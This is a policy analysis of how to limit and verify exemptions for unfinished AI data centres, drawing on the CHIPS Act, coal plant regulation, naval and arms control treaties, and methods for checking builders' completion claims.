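### The CHIPS Act's 5 and 10 percent limits

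Under the CHIPS Act's ten-year limits on expansion in China, an existing factory may add a cleanroom, a production line or other space if this raises its recorded capacity by no more than 5 percent. A factory that makes older kinds of chip may expand more, but it loses its status as an existing facility if such additions raise capacity by 10 percent or more, according to NIST.

Suppose a company's subsidy agreement records a factory's capacity as 100,000 wafers a year. The company can add space for 5,000 more if the factory makes advanced chips, or just under 10,000 more if it makes older chips. It can expand production of older chips further if at least 85 percent of the output, by value, ends up in products used in China or another country of concern. A company that breaks the limits may have to repay the whole subsidy.

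NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding; Revised Definition* (2023) applies the 5 percent limit to a series of additions as well as to a single one. Otherwise, a company could add 4 percent every year and increase capacity by almost half over the decade. Companies complained that the 5 percent limit would in practice freeze their factories for ten years, and some asked for the 10 percent threshold to rise to 15 or 25 percent. NIST refused to change either limit.

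NIST did concede on what counts as growth. Its draft had counted growth from new equipment, and companies objected that ordinary upgrades also raise output. The final rule counts only growth from added space, partly because a cleanroom's size does not change with demand and is easier to monitor than the number of wafers. A factory that uses better machines to produce 20 percent more wafers in the same room therefore stays within the limit.

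That gap is tolerable for Chinese chip factories because export controls separately restrict the machines they can buy. It would make a limit on compute buildout ineffective, since the invented site grew ninefold without any new space. A drafter can copy the CHIPS Act's percentages and its rule on a series of additions, but should measure growth in TPP.

### Old coal plants and the dispute over routine repair

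US air-pollution law has the longest record of what happens when an exemption has no end date. In 1970 Congress required new power plants to meet pollution standards but exempted existing ones, expecting owners to replace them eventually. But the standards made new plants more expensive, which gave owners a reason to keep the old ones running. In 1977 Congress tried to correct this by requiring old plants to meet the standards for new ones if their owners made a "major modification". That year's amendments also effectively required new coal plants to have scrubbers, which made losing the exemption very expensive.

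Owners and regulators then argued for decades about the difference between a major modification and routine maintenance. In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work dating back as far as 20 years. It wanted the plants to install modern pollution controls or close, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The companies replied that replacing steam tubes and turbine blades was routine maintenance.

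In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would make its plant more efficient and reliable. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company avoided the new standards only by agreeing not to run the plant harder than before. Like a TPP cap, that compromise let the owner improve the equipment without increasing total output.

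In 2003 EPA tried to settle the argument by setting a numerical limit. Owners could treat replacement work as routine if they spent no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost on it in a year. At that rate, an owner could rebuild a whole plant in five years without losing the exemption. A federal appeals court later struck the rule down.

### What the exemption did to investment and pollution

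The economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram tested whether the exemption kept old coal plants open and whether fear of losing it discouraged investment. Their 2006 paper, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, addressed the first question by comparing retirements in areas with stricter and looser standards for new plants. If exemptions keep old plants open, fewer should retire where new plants would face stricter standards.

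The simple comparison showed the opposite, with more retirements in strict areas. But an owner can replace a plant with one in a neighbouring county. When the economists accounted for this, they found that plants in strict areas were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were strict too. They called this evidence "suggestive", which is fair because strict areas differ from others in many ways besides their rules for new plants.

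Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) had a better test of the second question in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*. Enforcement became much tougher in the late 1990s, but plants that already had scrubbers had little to fear from losing their exemption, so the economists compared changes in spending at plants without scrubbers against this control group. They found that tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at the plants without scrubbers, but had no discernible effect on those plants' emissions or use of other inputs.

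Earlier studies that the two economists review also had mixed results. One, covering 1969 to 1983, found that regulation made the stock of power plants older but did not significantly change total emissions. Another, of factories and other plants in New York State during the 1980s, found that owners in areas with stricter rules were less likely to modify their plants, but that the rules had little effect on whether old plants closed.

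There is therefore fairly good evidence that owners avoid investments that could end their exemption, but weaker evidence that the exemption itself increases pollution. If replacing chips ended their exemption, data centre owners would probably keep old chips running well past the usual five or six years and repair them with second-hand parts. A government that only wants to limit computing power might accept this because the total would not rise, but a city worried about its grid would not, because old chips use far more electricity for the same work.

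### New owners and new customers

An exemption can belong to a site or to a company. If it ends when the owner changes, a bank that takes over the site after a default gets an almost worthless building. If it passes to any buyer, large companies can collect exempt sites. Capping each site's total computing power limits the harm, because a sale then changes who owns the computing power without adding any.

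Officials also need to know who owns each exempt project. SK Hynix had taken control of the Dalian factory before the 2022 controls, but the permission that BIS revoked in 2025 was still in the name of Intel's Chinese subsidiary. Requiring owners to report a sale within 30 days would keep the register accurate.

Whether a change of customer matters depends on the purpose of the ban. A city trying to save electricity has no reason to care who rents the chips. But a government worried about a foreign military should require approval for certain kinds of new customers, as the US rule on remote access does for Chinese-headquartered companies.

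### Four ways to limit an exemption

| Limit | What the regulator must monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Whether the site has stopped on the day | Owners lobby for an extension, and may lose the remaining value of the building |
| Capacity cap | The model and number of all chips on site | Needs repeated inspections and a reliable starting figure |
| Loss of status on modification | Every repair and replacement, and its purpose | Discourages efficient upgrades and causes disputes about routine work |
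| Periodic renewal | Compliance since the last approval, and any new plans | Lenders cannot rely on it, and officials can demand unrelated concessions |

An expiry date is the cheapest limit to enforce, but it doesn't restrict growth before that date. Ending an exemption when the site is modified is the worst choice for a data centre, because owners replace chips so often that officials would constantly have to decide whether routine work counted as a modification. Requiring renewal suits a government that has only a few exempt sites and expects the danger to change. Projects would be easier to finance if reviews took place every three years rather than annually, especially if the regulator could refuse renewal only for reasons listed in the rule.

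For most buildout limits, the best combination is a TPP cap with a fixed end date. A clause might read:

> The exemption certificate states the site's maximum TPP. The owner may repair or replace chips at any time, as long as the total TPP of all chips on site, including spares, stays within that maximum. During a replacement, disconnected chips do not count towards this total for up to 60 days. The exemption passes to a new owner who notifies the regulator within 30 days of the sale. The exemption ends on 31 December 2034.

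Counting spare chips prevents arguments about whether a stored chip is installed, though the maximum should then include a small allowance for spares. The 60 days let an owner bring in new chips before removing the old ones. An inspector would have to confirm that the old chips were disconnected, perhaps by checking the site's power use.

If the cutoff date were the end of 2026, the 2034 end date would give owners eight years. That is long enough to wear out the original chips, but an owner who replaced them in 2032 would have only two years to earn back the cost. Some owners would therefore stop investing well before 2034, and the building would still have years of use left when the exemption ended. A government could reduce that loss by letting the site continue after 2034 under whatever rules then applied to new data centres.

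## Checking a completion figure that the builder reports

Suppose the developer of the $4.0 billion data centre declares that it had incurred $1.2 billion in costs by the end of 1 March, exactly 30 percent of its budget. The true figure was $1.06 billion, or 26.5 percent. The other $140 million is the price of 350 servers that arrived on 20 March with an invoice dated 27 February. When an inspector visits in April, the developer can show all 1,000 servers it declared.

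A visit alone would not catch this developer, because it shows only what is on site now, and the inspector has to find out what was there on 1 March. To do that, the inspector has to fix a baseline for the cutoff date, collect dated records, compare them with evidence from outsiders, inspect the site, and resolve any differences.

Builders' public statements are a poor guide to their progress. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due that year showed no signs of construction. The Financial Times later compared satellite images of land clearing and foundations with permits and company statements, according to Network World's *Almost 40% of data center projects will be late this year* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported that the companies denied the delays.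 The Oxford Smith School quotes a researcher who calls inflated or postponed capacity "bragawatts". These reports are good evidence that builders are optimistic about opening dates, but they do not measure how often developers would lie about work already done if a false declaration carried a fine.

### Fixing the baseline

The builder's declaration should list each item, its cost and where it was on the cutoff date, so that an inspector can check every entry. With only a percentage, the inspector wouldn't know what to look for.

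The regulator should also order satellite images for the cutoff date, because the archives may have none. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page lists only seven high-resolution images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which is very small compared with the cost of a $4.0 billion project. A government that plans to announce a ban on 1 May with a cutoff of 1 March can photograph the known sites on 1 March, before developers have any reason to make them look closer to completion.

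Camera footage can be just as useful, since a camera at the loading dock would show whether 350 servers arrived in February or March. Security cameras are already standard in data centres, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), though a half-built site may have only its contractor's cameras. Operators do not keep footage forever, so the rule should require them to preserve it, along with gate logs, from the day of the announcement.

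### Dated records and outside evidence

| Evidence | Stage it shows | What it misses | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and customs records | Purchases and deliveries | Whether anyone installed the goods or moved them on | Backdate an invoice or name a false buyer |
| Reports by the lenders' engineer | Work finished before each loan payment | Work between visits, and sites without loans | Mislead the engineer or put pressure on one |
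| Permits and official sign-offs | The plan, then foundations, frame and wiring | Later changes of plan, and most computing hardware | Persuade an official to sign early |
| Grid-connection data | The date power came on and how much the site uses | Power generated on site, and what the power is for | Run electric heaters |
| Satellite images | Land clearing, foundations, shell and outdoor cooling | Almost everything indoors | Install empty or unconnected cooling units |
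| Thermal images | Whether a building gives off heat | Chips that are switched off | Run electric heaters |
| Serial-number counts | Servers present on the day of the visit | When they arrived, and whether they work | Put real labels on dummies or borrow servers |

The best records come from people who gain nothing from the exemption. In the example, the supplier and the developer agree on 27 February. But if the servers came from abroad and entered the country on 12 March, they cannot have been on site on 1 March, whatever date is on the invoice. The carrier's delivery note should confirm this. If the supplier shipped them from a domestic warehouse, there is no recent customs record, and the inspector has to rely on records from the carrier and the manufacturer.

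Banks that finance construction often hire an independent engineer to check the work before they release each payment. The engineer's report for the end of February, for example, might list every server on site at that date. Before the government announces a ban, the bank wants these reports to be strict, because it doesn't want to pay for work that hasn't been done. After the announcement, the bank wants the exemption nearly as much as the developer does, because an unfinished building that can't legally be completed is poor security for a loan. A regulator should therefore give more weight to reports that the engineer wrote before the announcement.

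Permits are more useful for measuring the whole project than its progress. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an application for an air-quality permit may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the capacity of the backup generators. That capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly often much lower.

Planned capacity also gives a rough test of the declared budget. Epoch AI now estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of server power, down from the $44 billion it published in 2025. At that rate, a site with 105 megawatts of server power should cost about $4.0 billion. A declared budget of $2 billion would be suspicious, but the developer that trimmed its budget by 12 percent to reach the threshold would pass the test, because real costs vary by more than that.

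Electricity use can test a claim that chips are already running, but not a claim about servers still in crates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a check and calls it power accounting. For example, 2,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each should use about 2.8 megawatts under full load. If the meter never passes one megawatt, most of the chips are idle or missing. The comparison is harder when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI servers and ordinary ones.

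Developers also report progress to other bodies, sometimes with the opposite incentive. Where a county taxes unfinished buildings by value, for example, a developer has reason to report little progress to the tax office and a lot to the regulator. An inspector should ask for both reports.

### How Epoch AI measures a site from above

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company documents. It first looks for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and a roof was added, but too coarse to count cooling fans.

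To estimate a data centre's capacity, Epoch AI buys sharper images and counts the cooling units. Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling limits how many servers a building can run. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It multiplies that capacity by the number of units, then divides by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, to estimate the power available for servers.

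At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Few sites offer such a direct check. Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could in theory be half or twice its model's estimate, but where it had another figure for comparison, the estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so they probably make the model look a little too accurate. It also estimates that 80 percent of its figures for server power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

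An estimate with that much error can't settle a case near a threshold. Suppose a site plans 200 megawatts of server power and the images suggest it has cooling for 60, or 30 percent. The 80 percent range runs from 43 to 84 megawatts, so the site could easily be 21 or 42 percent complete.

An inspector can avoid much of this error by comparing an image of the site with its approved plan. If the plan has 40 identical chillers and the image shows 12, then 30 percent of the chillers are in place, regardless of how much heat each removes. The image won't show whether they are connected.

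Estimates can also be badly wrong when analysts misidentify equipment or cannot see it. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although they can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists adds that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and so are some substations in hot countries.

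The database's coverage has grown quickly. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that in July 2026 it had more than 60 sites, with about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* reported that it had 96 sites by 18 November, of which 76 were operating and 20 were under construction. Epoch AI put the database's coverage at 46 percent on 3 December, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

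Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States. The database is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, and it leaves out planned sites where construction has not begun. A regulator with 200 unfinished projects to check would have to make its own estimates with the same method, because the database will not include most of them.

### Why chips are harder to see than buildings

The Huawei campus shows how much an outsider can learn about construction. Epoch AI dated the work on each building and found signs that three were running by August 2026. In one image, moving fans on the cooling towers left coloured smears. In another, water vapour seemed to be rising from a tower. A fourth building looked finished but showed no such signs, a fifth was under construction, and a sixth had not been started.

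If the project consists of those six buildings, four finished shells make it 67 percent complete. One unconfirmed report says the campus could grow to 50 buildings, in which case the same four shells would make it 8 percent complete. The regulator can't tell from satellite images which plan it should use.

Judging the Horinger campus by its building shells alone would also have been misleading. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three zones, but the northern ones had far fewer cooling towers. They concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

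Even when the cooling is visible, the estimate of the chips inside is much less certain. Epoch AI usually guesses the chip model from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, then works out how many such chips the available power could support. For Huawei's site, it also assumed that the racks were about 76 percent full, the reported average for the surrounding area. Cottier and Bye estimate that the running buildings hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

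A developer could remove half the servers in a weekend without changing the roof or the number of cooling towers. Thermal images might show less heat, but they cannot show what produces it. Builders often test power and cooling systems with large electric heaters before the servers arrive, and in thermal images those heaters would look much like working chips.

Companies that sell satellite analysis use fairly coarse scales. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* describes a service that rates each project from 0 to 7 and makes one or two thermal drone flights a week. If the steps were equal, each would cover about 14 percentage points. Such a scale is precise enough to expose a builder who claims 60 percent but has only cleared the land, but not one who claims 30 percent and has reached 26.5.

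### Counting servers that may be dummies

A US smuggling case suggests how someone could defeat a count of serial numbers, the obvious way to check chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. The press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, says a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and secretly sent many of them to China, while false documents named that company as the final user.

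When the manufacturer's compliance team came to check, the defendants allegedly showed it thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, security cameras recorded one defendant and a broker allegedly using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to dummies and boxes.

The defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Whatever a court decides about the co-founder, an inspector who only reads the stickers on servers has not verified the servers themselves.

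Scher and Thiergart likewise warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined opponent. They suggest giving each chip a secret key that it can use to prove its identity. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it is unclear how well it would withstand tampering.

A cheaper test is to switch on some of the servers. If 350 of 1,000 servers are dummies and the inspector picks 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one dummy is about 98.7 percent (1 − 0.65¹⁰). If only 50 are dummies, the chance falls to about 40 percent, and the inspector needs to test nearly 60 servers to raise it to 95 percent. The inspector, not the owner, must choose the servers and stay with them until the test is over. A site without grid power could use a portable generator to test a standard air-cooled server, but servers that need liquid cooling would be harder to test.

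Every server in the opening example is genuine, so this test would find nothing. Serial numbers would still help, because the manufacturer can say when it shipped each one. If all sites report to one register, officials can also see whether two of them have claimed the same server.

### Resolving the differences

The inspector in the example finds delivery records from before 1 March for 650 servers, and a February invoice but a March customs entry for 350. The regulator should show the developer the conflict and set a deadline for an explanation. Perhaps the customs entry belongs to a different shipment. If the developer cannot show that, the regulator removes the 350 servers from the list and the site's completion figure falls to 26.5 percent.

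Estimates can also differ when nobody is lying. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147 as the most trustworthy. A research group can rely on its judgement like this, but a regulator that did so would risk a lawsuit. The rule should specify in advance which evidence takes precedence. For example, a carrier's dated record could override the developer's own, and an engineer's measurement on site could override an estimate from an image.

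The amount of checking should depend on how close the site is to the threshold. If a developer declares 70 percent and the images show a finished shell with most of its cooling in place, an error of ten points doesn't matter. At 31 percent, every large invoice is worth tracing. If the evidence still leaves doubt, the developer should have to prove that the site meets the threshold, since it has most of the records.

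A developer may report a wrong figure by mistake, for example by counting servers when it pays for them rather than on delivery, as the rule requires. It should lose the exemption if the corrected figure is too low, but pay a fine only if it knew its declaration was false.

### Looking for bunching

The declarations may also show bunching, an unusual cluster of values just on the favourable side of a threshold, which no single inspection could reveal. Suppose 200 projects should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent complete, so that each band of five percentage points contains about 10. If the regulator instead finds 3 projects between 25 and 30 percent and 17 between 30 and 35, the declared values are bunched just above 30 percent.

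If each of those 20 projects were equally likely to fall on either side of 30 percent, the result would be like getting 3 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 1,351 have 3 heads or fewer (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140), so the probability of 3 heads or fewer is about 0.13 percent.

That makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not prove that anyone lied. Developers may have worked faster to pass 30 percent, as the example developer could by taking early delivery of 350 servers. If the cutoff date came before anyone knew about the ban, the bunching suggests false reports. If developers had two months' notice, faster work could explain all of the bunching.

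A cluster at 30 percent could also have other innocent explanations. Developers may round 29.6 percent up to 30, so the form should ask for a decimal place. The regulator can also check for similar clusters at 20 and 40 percent, which would suggest rounding because the threshold gives developers no reason to report those figures. If declarations are voluntary, developers below 30 percent may not file, which would leave a gap just below the threshold even if everyone told the truth.

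The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the projects are independent. If one company owns 8 of the 17 and measures them all the same way, the evidence is much weaker. A regulator that runs the test separately in 20 provinces has about a 2.5 percent chance of finding a result this extreme in at least one of them, even if nobody has manipulated anything.

Bunching doesn't show that any particular project filed a false report. About 10 of the 17 projects in the upper band would have been there anyway, so only about 7 are unexpected. Even if 7 projects filed false reports, a project picked at random from the band would more likely than not be honest. The pattern therefore justifies inspecting all 17 projects, but not refusing an exemption to any of them.

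The test is also of little use to a city with few projects. If only four declarations fall near the threshold, and each is equally likely to be above or below it, all four will be above it by chance one time in 16.

### How many sites to inspect

Suppose a false report is worth $100 million to a developer if nobody detects it. A developer that is caught loses that gain and pays a $300 million fine. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected profit from lying, in millions of dollars, is 100 × (1 − *p*) − 300 × *p*, or 100 − 400*p*. The developer can therefore expect to lose money by lying if *p* exceeds 25 percent.

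Inspections miss some false reports. If an inspection detects a false report 80 percent of the time, the regulator must inspect more than 31.25 percent of projects to keep the chance of detection above 25 percent (0.3125 × 0.8 = 0.25). For 200 projects, it needs at least 63 inspections. If 140 of them declare 30 percent or more and the regulator inspects only those, since the others get no exemption, it needs about 44.

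The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| Case | Detection needed | Share of projects to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 31% |
| The gain is $400 million and the fine stays at $300 million | 57% | 71% |
| The developer can pay only $50 million of the fine | 67% | 83% |
| Inspections catch only 40 percent of false reports | 25% | 63% |

A fixed fine is therefore too weak for the largest sites. A fine of three times the gain would keep the required detection rate at 25 percent for sites of any size. The third case is a real danger if each data centre belongs to a separate company with few assets. The regulator could require a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company before it grants the exemption.

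The calculation assumes that the developer cares only about its average profit and knows the chance of an inspection. The regulator must also choose sites at random, so that a developer cannot tell whether it will be inspected. Many developers would be more cautious than the calculation assumes, particularly if executives could go to prison. In the Super Micro case, the most serious charge carries up to 20 years. But developers may also overestimate their chances of avoiding detection, which would make a 31 percent inspection rate too low.

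The regulator can inspect some sites more often than others. It makes sense to visit every site that declares between 30 and 35 percent completion, where a small lie is enough to qualify. But the rest still need random inspections, or developers will learn to declare 36 percent. Those inspections should also catch a higher share of false declarations, because a larger lie is easier to detect from outside.

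Inspectors may also wrongly accuse honest developers. If they do so 5 percent of the time, 44 visits to honest developers would lead to about two false accusations, each with a possible $300 million fine. A second team should confirm any accusation before the regulator imposes a fine.

### Local officials who want the project to pass

If a city has invested in a data centre, its own inspectors may keep quiet when they find that the builder has reported a false completion figure.

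Suppose inspectors notice 80 percent of the false reports they check but pass on only half of those. Each inspection of a false report then has a 40 percent chance of exposing it to the regulator, who must cover 63 percent of projects to make lying unprofitable. If inspectors pass on only a quarter, the chance falls to 20 percent, and lying stays profitable even if the regulator inspects every site.

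To check a builder's completion figure, the central regulator could send inspectors from another province, chosen at random and paid from its own budget, rather than order more inspections by the same local inspectors. It could also have a second team repeat a random sample of local inspections without knowing the first team's results. If the second team often finds problems that the first did not report, the regulator can re-examine every project that the first team approved.

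Regulators can also use outside evidence to check local officials' claims. When a local government announced that one of the buildings at Huawei's campus had completed its "completion acceptance filing" in September 2026, Epoch AI could compare the claim with August images that showed little construction activity. It treated the filing as evidence of a finished building and allowed three more months for the servers. A regulator should likewise not accept a certificate for the building shell as proof that the chips are installed.

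Publishing each declaration would let other people look for mistakes. A competitor whose project narrowly missed the threshold has a strong reason to check the sites that passed, though it also has a reason to make weak accusations. Workers know more than these outsiders. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and an electrician who remembers that a hall was empty on 1 March could expose a lie that can't be detected from the paperwork. Whistleblowers' rewards and legal protection should come from the central government if the local government wants the project built.

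Central inspectors with a quota of projects to cancel may be biased against the developer, so the developer needs a right of appeal to someone without a quota. Local officials may be just as keen for a project to fail, for example in an American county where voters oppose data centres.

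## Verifying a freeze on computing capacity between rival states

A regulator can order a domestic builder to hand over its invoices and fine it for lying, but it has no such power over a site in a rival country, whose government may want the builder's false figure to be accepted. Two rivals that agree to freeze computing capacity must decide which unfinished sites each may complete and how each will check the other's claims. Governments have faced the same problem with unfinished weapons for more than a century.

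### The battleship Mutsu

When the Washington naval conference opened on 12 November 1921, the United States proposed that the main naval powers stop building battleships and scrap most of those under construction. Its list of Japanese ships to scrap included the Mutsu. Japan replied that the Mutsu was already finished, had run its trials and had a full crew.

American and British delegates suspected that the ship was unfinished, because the Japanese navy had commissioned it on 24 October, only 19 days before the conference. A navy can commission a ship whenever it likes, so the date was weak evidence that the shipyard had finished.

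The Mutsu mattered because it carried 16-inch guns, the most powerful then afloat. The American plan would have left the United States and Japan with one such battleship each and Britain with none. If Japan kept the Mutsu, it would have two.

Japan kept the battleship Mutsu and gave up an older one instead. In return, the United States completed two ships it had offered to scrap, the Colorado and the West Virginia, and Britain won the right to build two new ones. Both countries agreed to scrap older ships when the new ones were ready. The long-term limits rose from 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan to 525,000 and 315,000. The dispute over one ship therefore raised the three countries' combined limit by 65,000 tons, or 5 percent.

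The negotiators bargained over which ships would survive and then listed them by name, which left little room for later arguments about what counted as complete. The percentage complete did not decide the choice. The US Navy had finished about three-quarters of the Washington, a sister ship of the Colorado, and later sank it as a target.

### Silos and submarines in SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years in an interim agreement signed on 26 May 1972 as part of SALT I. Each side promised not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July, but could finish any it had already begun, even if it had only dug the hole.

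For submarines, the baseline was the number of launchers "operational and under construction" on the day of signing. A protocol set this baseline at 656 launchers for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. Either side could exceed its baseline, up to limits of 710 and 950 respectively, only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. Soviet negotiators claimed more submarines under construction than American intelligence had counted. Each extra submarine carried 16 missiles, so counting it in the baseline let the Soviet Union keep 16 old launchers it would otherwise have had to retire.

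The agreement did not provide for on-site inspections. Each side relied on its own "national technical means", mainly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. But neither had to change its existing construction practices, so Soviet shipyards could keep building submarines under a roof.

Satellites were good for counting missile silos, which take months to dig in open ground. Analysts could also count submarines in the water, but had to infer how many were still in the building halls. Data centres resemble both, because the shell goes up in the open but the chips arrive later, out of sight.

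### The Chashma reactors

The countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group export nuclear technology and agree not to sell reactors to most countries that, like Pakistan, refuse to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. When China joined in 2004, it had built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to supply a second. The other members accepted both as earlier commitments.

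In 2010 China's plans to supply Pakistan with a third and a fourth reactor became widely known. China argued that an agreement the two countries had made before 2004 also covered these reactors. American officials objected that China had not mentioned them when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group decides by consensus and cannot punish a member, so China went ahead, and both reactors were running by the end of 2017.

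An exemption for "existing agreements" can cover projects that nobody has designed yet. A long-term chip supply contract with no fixed quantity would create the same loophole in a computing freeze. To avoid it, the two states could attach a closed list that gives each exempt site's location, boundaries and planned capacity.

### How the cutoff sets the size of the freeze

Suppose a state has 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in operation and is building five more sites of 1 gigawatt each, which are 10, 25, 35, 60 and 90 percent complete. If a freeze exempts all five, the state's capacity can grow by 100 percent. If it exempts only sites at least 30 percent complete, three can go ahead and capacity can grow by 60 percent. A 50 percent cutoff exempts two sites and allows 40 percent growth.

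Suppose its rival also has 5 gigawatts in operation and five 1-gigawatt sites under construction, but those sites are 5, 32, 40, 45 and 48 percent complete.

| Exempt sites | First state's final capacity | Rival's final capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All unfinished sites | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| At least 30 percent complete | 8 GW | 9 GW |
| At least 50 percent complete | 7 GW | 5 GW |
| None | 5 GW | 5 GW |

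The first state will prefer a 50 percent cutoff, which leaves it 2 gigawatts ahead, while the rival will prefer 30 percent, which puts the rival 1 gigawatt ahead. Each can defend its choice on neutral grounds, for example that a site is not really under way until it is half built, or that most of the construction money is hard to recover once a site is 30 percent built.

They will also disagree about the date. If each site takes 30 months to build, the rival's sites at 40, 45 and 48 percent complete would all reach 50 percent within about three months. If the states have agreed on a 50 percent cutoff but not a date, the rival can gain 3 gigawatts by prolonging the talks. The first state would gain nothing in that time, because its site at 35 percent would reach only 45 percent.

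False reporting also brings a larger gain than in a domestic scheme. If the rival's site reported at 32 percent is really at 28 percent, the false figure adds a gigawatt, or 20 percentage points of growth.

The two states could avoid measuring how complete each site is by agreeing on equal allowances, such as 3 gigawatts each, to use at any sites they choose. Each would probably finish the sites closest to completion, which would also waste the least money. But a state with only 1 gigawatt under construction could start another 2 gigawatts from nothing, much as Britain gained two new battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty. States of different sizes would also argue about the ratio between their allowances, as Japan did in the treaty negotiations in 1921.

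An allowance in gigawatts would not fully limit computing power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The agreement would also need a cap on total processing performance (TPP).

### How much the extra capacity matters

If a freeze on computing capacity supports a pause in AI development, extra computing power shortens the time in which one state could secretly catch up with the most advanced AI. The economist Gan (2026) models such a pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

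If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts cheating after two years, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has far more computing power to cheat with. The leader then has less time to discover the violation and respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In the model's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the time available falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

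Growth under the three cutoffs would be 100, 60 or 40 percent, equal to six, about four or about three months of the growth that Gan's model assumes. By month 18.9, computing power in the model has grown almost ninefold. If a freeze stopped all other growth, the two countries would stay well short of that level even with every unfinished site exempted. Stopping new projects therefore matters much more than the choice between a 30 and a 50 percent cutoff.

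That conclusion assumes that the exemptions help both countries equally. In the same model, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A cutoff that helps only the weaker country could do more damage than one that lets both grow. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of real capabilities. The conclusion also assumes that each government knows what the agreement is worth to it.

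### Two plans for existing and unfinished sites

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements aim to control how chips are used, for instance by preventing very large training runs. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips and checking records of the training done on them, and later proposals build on that work. Verifying a capacity freeze requires less information, since each state only has to know how many chips the other has and where they are.

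Mauricio Baker and four colleagues describe six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical. Security features inside a chip could record what it does, devices on the network could sample the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In their scheme, each layer could eventually detect a violation without the others, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

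Owners of existing data centres would declare their large computing clusters, and inspectors would check for undeclared ones. For unfinished data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction and compare them with the design. Data centre inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. This would suit exempt sites particularly well, because inspectors could also see the power and cooling that limit how many chips a site can hold.

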